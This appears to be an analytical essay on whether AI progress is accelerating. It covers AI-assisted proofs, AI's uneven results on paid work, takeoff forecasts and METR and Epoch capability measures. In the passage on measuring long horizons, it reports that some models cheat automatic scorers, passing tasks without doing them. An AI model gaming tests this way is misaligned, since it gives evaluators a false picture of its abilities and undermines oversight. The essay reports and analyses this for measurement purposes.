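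Mathematicians have verified the proof but understand it much less well. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code of the shorter version under human direction, and that no mathematician had read the code through when it appeared. Rubinstein's account for human readers, written with help from three AI systems, ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Until someone finishes such an account, it will be hard to tell whether Claude invented new concepts. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize considers the ability to invent concepts the main remaining gap.

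Alpöge contributed a lot. He worked with Claude for about six weeks, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a method from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times summarizes an account in which Alpöge replaced this method with a series of transformations and Claude determined how many the argument needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in them. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The only evidence of who did what is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run is probably better evidence of what AI can do without expert guidance.

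A person may also have proved the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral adviser, thought it credible and saw no major gaps. If Masullo is right, the comparison between Claude and people is mostly about speed.

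Few people had expected this so soon. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

A few famous successes don't show that discoveries in general have accelerated. METR, a research organization that measures AI agents' abilities, published a note on 14 August 2026 that addresses this question. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such series are better evidence than individual successes because they also cover the years before the models. But the note came out before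 the Navier–Stokes result, the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof, so its mathematical series needs an update.

### Results on paid work

The mathematician Kit Yates thinks AI has now overtaken people in what he calls arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). A person with that much mathematical ability could learn most office jobs, but the evidence on paid work gives little reason to think that current models could.

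Two tests from 2025 used real professional work and produced very different results. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as game development and architecture. The best agent at launch completed only 2.5% of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

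Both results predate the models of 2026, so neither shows how well Astra would do. The gap between them is still informative because the tasks differ. A GDPval task usually has a clear brief and a limited product, such as a report or spreadsheet. A freelance project takes longer and has more parts, and one corrupt or missing file can make the whole delivery worthless.

In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that recent AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Passing the tests shows that a repair works in the cases they cover, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards.

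In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Releases can grow less than coding activity even if the code is good. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. The release then takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so a team can publish about 30% more. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads is harder to discount, because software that nobody uses has little value.

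The AI-run shop in San Francisco is a small but direct test of management. It lost $62,000 in its first four months, and Huxiu blames poor judgement by the AI manager, which fell behind with the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. A competent manager would rarely make these mistakes, although many new shops lose money.

AI use is also spreading fairly slowly among firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, based on a US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. This share is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a firm where a few people draft emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that has automated a department. Heavier use also does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used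 AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff, though this may be because growing companies find it easier to invest in AI.

### Why success at proofs may not carry over to jobs

Proofs in Lean meet Wei's conditions for easy training, because a program can check them cheaply. The same check lets developers run a trained model many times and throw away the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

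*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts has a 99% chance of finding a proof in 5,000 independent attempts. The proof assistant's kernel identifies the valid proof, and the failed attempts waste only computation.

Most jobs don't allow thousands of attempts. A manager, for example, can't sign 5,000 leases and keep the best. Suppose a project has 20 steps, a model does each one correctly 95% of the time, and nobody notices a mistake until the end. The chance that the whole project is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can do well on individual steps and still be a poor choice for the whole job.

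Jobs also depend on information that nobody has written down, such as which customer needs careful handling or why the firm stopped using its last supplier. A new employee learns this in a few months, while current models lose most of what they learn when a run ends. By contrast, almost everything relevant to a mathematical problem is in its statement or in published work. Business judgement also does not meet Wei's conditions, because the results of a decision may take a year to appear and depend partly on luck.

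The Riemann proof is evidence against the view that models can do only short, self-contained tasks. Volunteers who analysed the original code found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked, as ITHome reports. Keeping such a large structure consistent is an achievement, even with a kernel to catch the errors. So models can manage very long projects when they get reliable feedback along the way, but it is still unclear how well they do without it.

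### Slow adoption or missing ability

People who think AGI has arrived can reply that adoption always lags behind ability, as Cowen predicted when he called o3 AGI. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around them. Companies now have to give models access to their data, decide who is liable for mistakes and change how people work together.

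This explains much of the Census figures, since a firm that has never tried AI provides no evidence about what AI can do. It doesn't explain failures in cases where people had already given AI the work. The owners of the San Francisco shop had put an AI in charge, and the maintainers in METR's study were judging finished fixes.

Economists could learn more by following a single model after its release. If users get much more out of it a year later, with the same model and harness, they needed time to learn how to use it. If their output rises only when a better model comes out, the model's ability was the limit. Economists could also compare established firms with new companies, which have no old procedures to replace. New companies should pull well ahead if adoption is the main obstacle, but run into the same errors if the models' ability is. The Census Bureau could ask firms that have given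 up on AI whether they stopped because of cost, legal risk or unreliable work.

Freelance work may provide the clearest answer, because a client can accept a finished file without reorganizing anything. If current models could complete most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a client's satisfaction while freelancers' earnings held steady, slow adoption would probably explain the steady earnings. If the models still failed most of the projects, clients could not fix that by reorganizing.

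## Forecasts of a fast takeoff and of gradual change

A few companies could automate their own research long before most businesses work out how to use AI. Forecasts of takeoff therefore depend more on when AI systems will be able to do all of AI research, and how long it will then take to reach AI far beyond human ability, than on how soon shops and freelancers adopt AI. People often merge the two dates into a single "timeline". Suppose one forecaster expects full automation of research in 2040 and superintelligence six months later, while another expects automation in 2027 and superintelligence in 2042. Only the first expects a fast takeoff, even though the second expects automation 13 years sooner.

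### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast. In this scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up research on its successors, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. The median can fall years after the most likely year because the later possibilities are spread over a long period.

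The project has since built a forecasting model around several milestones, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and later posts define roughly as follows:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
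- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.
- Superintelligence: AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AC and SAR definitions don't require a list of tasks, but nobody can observe these milestones directly, because no company is likely to face such a choice. SAR also isn't quite full automation. A company whose AI systems could outperform an all-human research team might still do better using both AI and people, in which case people would still limit the pace of research.

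The project's best guess was that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year. One of its members said on a podcast that it could happen five times faster or several times slower, a range of about ten weeks to several years.

The forecast dates have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025 the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

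In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, but nobody knew how long a time horizon would amount to AC. They now preferred to estimate how many times as fast software engineers work with AI, subtract 1, and extrapolate the remainder using its doubling time. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the remainder of 0.5 doubles every six months, they work 2 times as fast after six months, 3 times after a year and 5 times after eighteen months.

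The largest revision followed METR's report of 5 November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. During 2025, Lifland had moved his median for AGI later, from 2031 to 2035.

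Lifland and colleagues used several methods. One extrapolates the recent rate of improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, and gives SAR in July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating how much faster its staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate.

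These results are only partly independent, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. The February date is especially fragile. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, so requiring runs to match that acceleration leaves only the more extreme ones. The date moves later when the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

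Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

In the spring, Todd forecast in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that existing trends would lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could cut this to one or two. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's data to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

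### Forecasts from inside the companies

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the odds of AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. This milestone is stricter than SAR because it excludes any human help. Clark's odds concern only when AI takes over research, so someone could accept them and still expect slow progress afterwards.

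In September more than 20 researchers, including Clark, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a more cautious statement. According to Exame, a Brazilian magazine, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. Such a system might still need people to choose the projects.

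Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry." AI already speeds up its own development, but people still direct the work, so he can't mean fully automated self-improvement. The essay is mainly a proposal to slow down, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Mowshowitz notes that by early December Amodei had published a second part on what AI legislation should include.

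Proposals like Amodei's make the forecasts harder to check. If companies slow down and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, Lifland and colleagues can fairly say that their condition of no substantial slowdown wasn't met, and critics can reply that SAR wouldn't have arrived anyway. Forecasters could avoid some of this argument by saying beforehand which companies would have to pause, and for how long, for it to count as a substantial slowdown.

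### Christiano's continuous but quick takeoff

In 2018, Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if they continue on the current path without slowing down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

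Christiano's change of view is smaller than it sounds, because he doesn't rely on a sudden breakthrough. In lectures the same month, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computation, but it also receives far more investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart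 from the timing.

In Christiano's view, AI's abilities could rise smoothly, with each model somewhat better than the last, while the time between models shrank from months to weeks. People inside AI companies would see every step but have little time to respond.

The economic part of Christiano's old position looks harder to defend. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his test. The takeoff would be slow only if the economy took several years to respond to superintelligence.

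### The case for gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They argue that a new method changes the world only after people turn it into products and then reorganize their work around them, which takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But their argument about how long society takes to adapt doesn't rule out very fast progress inside a few laboratories.

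Narayanan addressed that possibility in September 2026, after Anthropic published its automation chart. He listed six things that people conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. He cites software engineering as a precedent, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over any research task that people can specify, while people keep doing the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize. He also worries that researchers who use the same models will end up with similar ideas, so the field will advance less even though each researcher produces more.

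If METR's estimate is right, it is evidence against one part of this, because automation at Anthropic has been followed by faster progress. It doesn't show that the remaining steps will follow. That depends mainly on whether AI can learn to decide what is worth trying. The AI Futures Project expects this research taste to keep improving with each model. If it does, the work Narayanan reserves for people will gradually disappear.

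Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. He argues that much of reasoning models' improvement comes from using more computation for each answer. Users have to pay for that computation with every answer, so developers can't keep multiplying it for long.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes a similar prediction about training. Suppose a company triples its total computation every year and devotes 1% of it to reinforcement learning in the first year, 10% in the second and 50% in the third. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows 30-fold in the second year and 15-fold in the third. After that, it can only triple each year unless its share rises further. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying computation by the same factor, the yearly gain falls to about a third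 of its initial size.

Ord's argument applies to one source of progress, and better training methods could make up for the loss. The post itself gave a median of about three years to AGI and put the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found in October that progress was still on the faster trend that began in 2024. Ord's own prediction is mostly about years still in the future.

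Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. He still expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who hosted Naam's piece on his blog, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion.

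In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used figures from inside the companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's tests give task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. Correcting for that would still leave the projections three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

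Exponential growth could close even the full 33-fold gap in about five doublings. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. The comparison is good evidence that clean tests overstate how much research AI can do unaided, but weaker evidence about the trend. Staff may give harder tasks to better models, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved.

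Some researchers who doubt a fast takeoff still give it a substantial chance. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed a software-only singularity, meaning a software intelligence explosion strong enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Both think the world needs a plan for the fast case, and a 20% chance is high enough to justify one.

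The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are much further from Kokotajlo's. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's median date was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. An expert who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050.

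### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast made | Source | Event and definition | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence | During 2027, the most likely year; medians later | None stated |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | AC: a company would give up its human engineers before its coding AI | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 | None stated |
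| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050; superforecasters 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027; roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| September 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and colleagues | AI automates research projects lasting months | Possibly by mid-2028 | Tentative trends continue |
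| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | SAR: AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human team without AI | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | SAR, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
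| November 2026 | Christiano, in Patel | Superintelligence: much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers don't slow down |
| November 2026 | Erdil and Kokotajlo, in Patel | Software-only singularity: a long feedback loop on fixed hardware | Erdil 10–20% within three years; Kokotajlo over 50% | Kokotajlo: no substantial slowdown |

The forecasts of the institute's experts and of Lifland and colleagues differ by more than 20 years, and different definitions don't explain the gap. TED-AI must beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it far sooner. Timing explains some of the gap, since the experts answered before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and METR's report. Most of the rest probably comes from disagreement about whether automated research would speed itself up. A strong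 feedback loop could bring all the missing abilities within a year or two of SAR, while without such a loop researchers might need decades to develop them separately.

### The record so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that by the end of 2025, quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. The takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the 65% pace, and from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at the 75% pace.

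These averages combine very different measures. The authors estimated that AI was helping researchers only about 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, while data centres and benchmark scores were much closer to schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers in 2026, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

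Todd compared forecasts from a wider group, including members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with later results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and allowing 6 to 18 months for what they promised in six would have worked well.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
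| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
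| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

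These errors are a good reason to distrust the institute's median of 2050, and the institute has said that its median expert seems to underestimate progress substantially. But they don't show that Kokotajlo is right. Mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, and forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been little. A decision about what to research is harder to check than a proof, so progress on making such decisions could be closer to the slow forecasts.

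If METR is right, forecasters have also underestimated AI's effect on research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough well outside the existing trend.

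No forecaster has a track record of predicting how long it takes to get from automated research to superintelligence, because nobody has seen even the start of that period. The next few months will test only a claim about when very capable AI arrives, namely Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

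## Whether public measures show faster progress

Most takeoff forecasts extrapolate a measured trend, and two public measures go back far enough to be useful. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. A feedback loop would make progress keep accelerating, and neither measure clearly shows this.

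### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The time an expert needs turned out to predict very well whether a model would succeed, so METR can summarize a model's results as a logistic curve of success against task length. On a logarithmic scale of length, the curve is

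*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of a task, *P*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, where the same curve gives 80%, is *h*/4^(1/*b*).

The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with a *b* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 30% chance of completing a 20-hour task, and its chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second estimate is unreliable, since METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. But the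 shallow curve explains how a model can finish some jobs that take a person all day and still fail at some that take a person ten minutes.

The relevant horizon depends on how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can check the result. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, so the choice of threshold has little effect on estimates of how fast models are improving.

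The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, not the time an agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

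### The trend from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update, and the later rows come from separate METR results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
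| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | Measured on newer, longer tasks |

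The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It was 196 days for all models since 2019 (3.6-fold growth per year), 131 days for models since 2023 (6.9-fold), and 89 days for models since 2024 (17-fold).

Part of this speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. With either set, though, progress since 2024 was clearly faster than the long-run trend.

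METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting and corrected it on 3 March 2026. The mistake was in the regularization term, which discourages extreme values when there is little data. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, so it makes little difference to a trend that covers many doublings.

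*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, reached a similar conclusion. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although people sometimes failed the task or nobody attempted it. ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

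### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that the measurement is "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. METR called the task set "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

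Cheating makes the problem worse, because some models get a pass from the automatic scorer without doing the task. METR published three incompatible values for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it scored such runs, and did not consider its figures robust. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, these rates correspond to 50% horizons of about 10, 33 and 85 hours.

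*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months). That is close to the pace of 2024 and 2025 and, if anything, a little slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

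The new tests also included work that requires judgement, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for automating research, but an overall time horizon dominated by checkable tasks would not show it.

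The horizons in OpenAI's records of real research work are much shorter but have also been rising fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each month and staff may have changed which tasks they delegated, but it still suggests faster growth than Naam found at 80% success.

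### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, and Epoch AI's index joins their short records into a long one. It borrows a method from school testing, called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. In simplified form, the expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

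where *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch looks for the values that best match all the published scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

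For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 150, both with an *a* of 0.1. A model with an ability of 140 would score 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 would score 95% and 50%. Under the formula, the same difference of 10 in ability produces a gap of only 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark, which is nearly saturated, but 23 on the hard one.

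Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch found that the best score on its index had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The pace has been fairly steady since then, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These small differences could easily come from the choice of dates and models.

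The ECI and METR's time horizon measure agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year, and every four months at 15 points a year. METR's data show a doubling time of about seven months over the long run and three to four months in recent years. This agreement makes it less likely that the faster trend comes from an error in either measure, although both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

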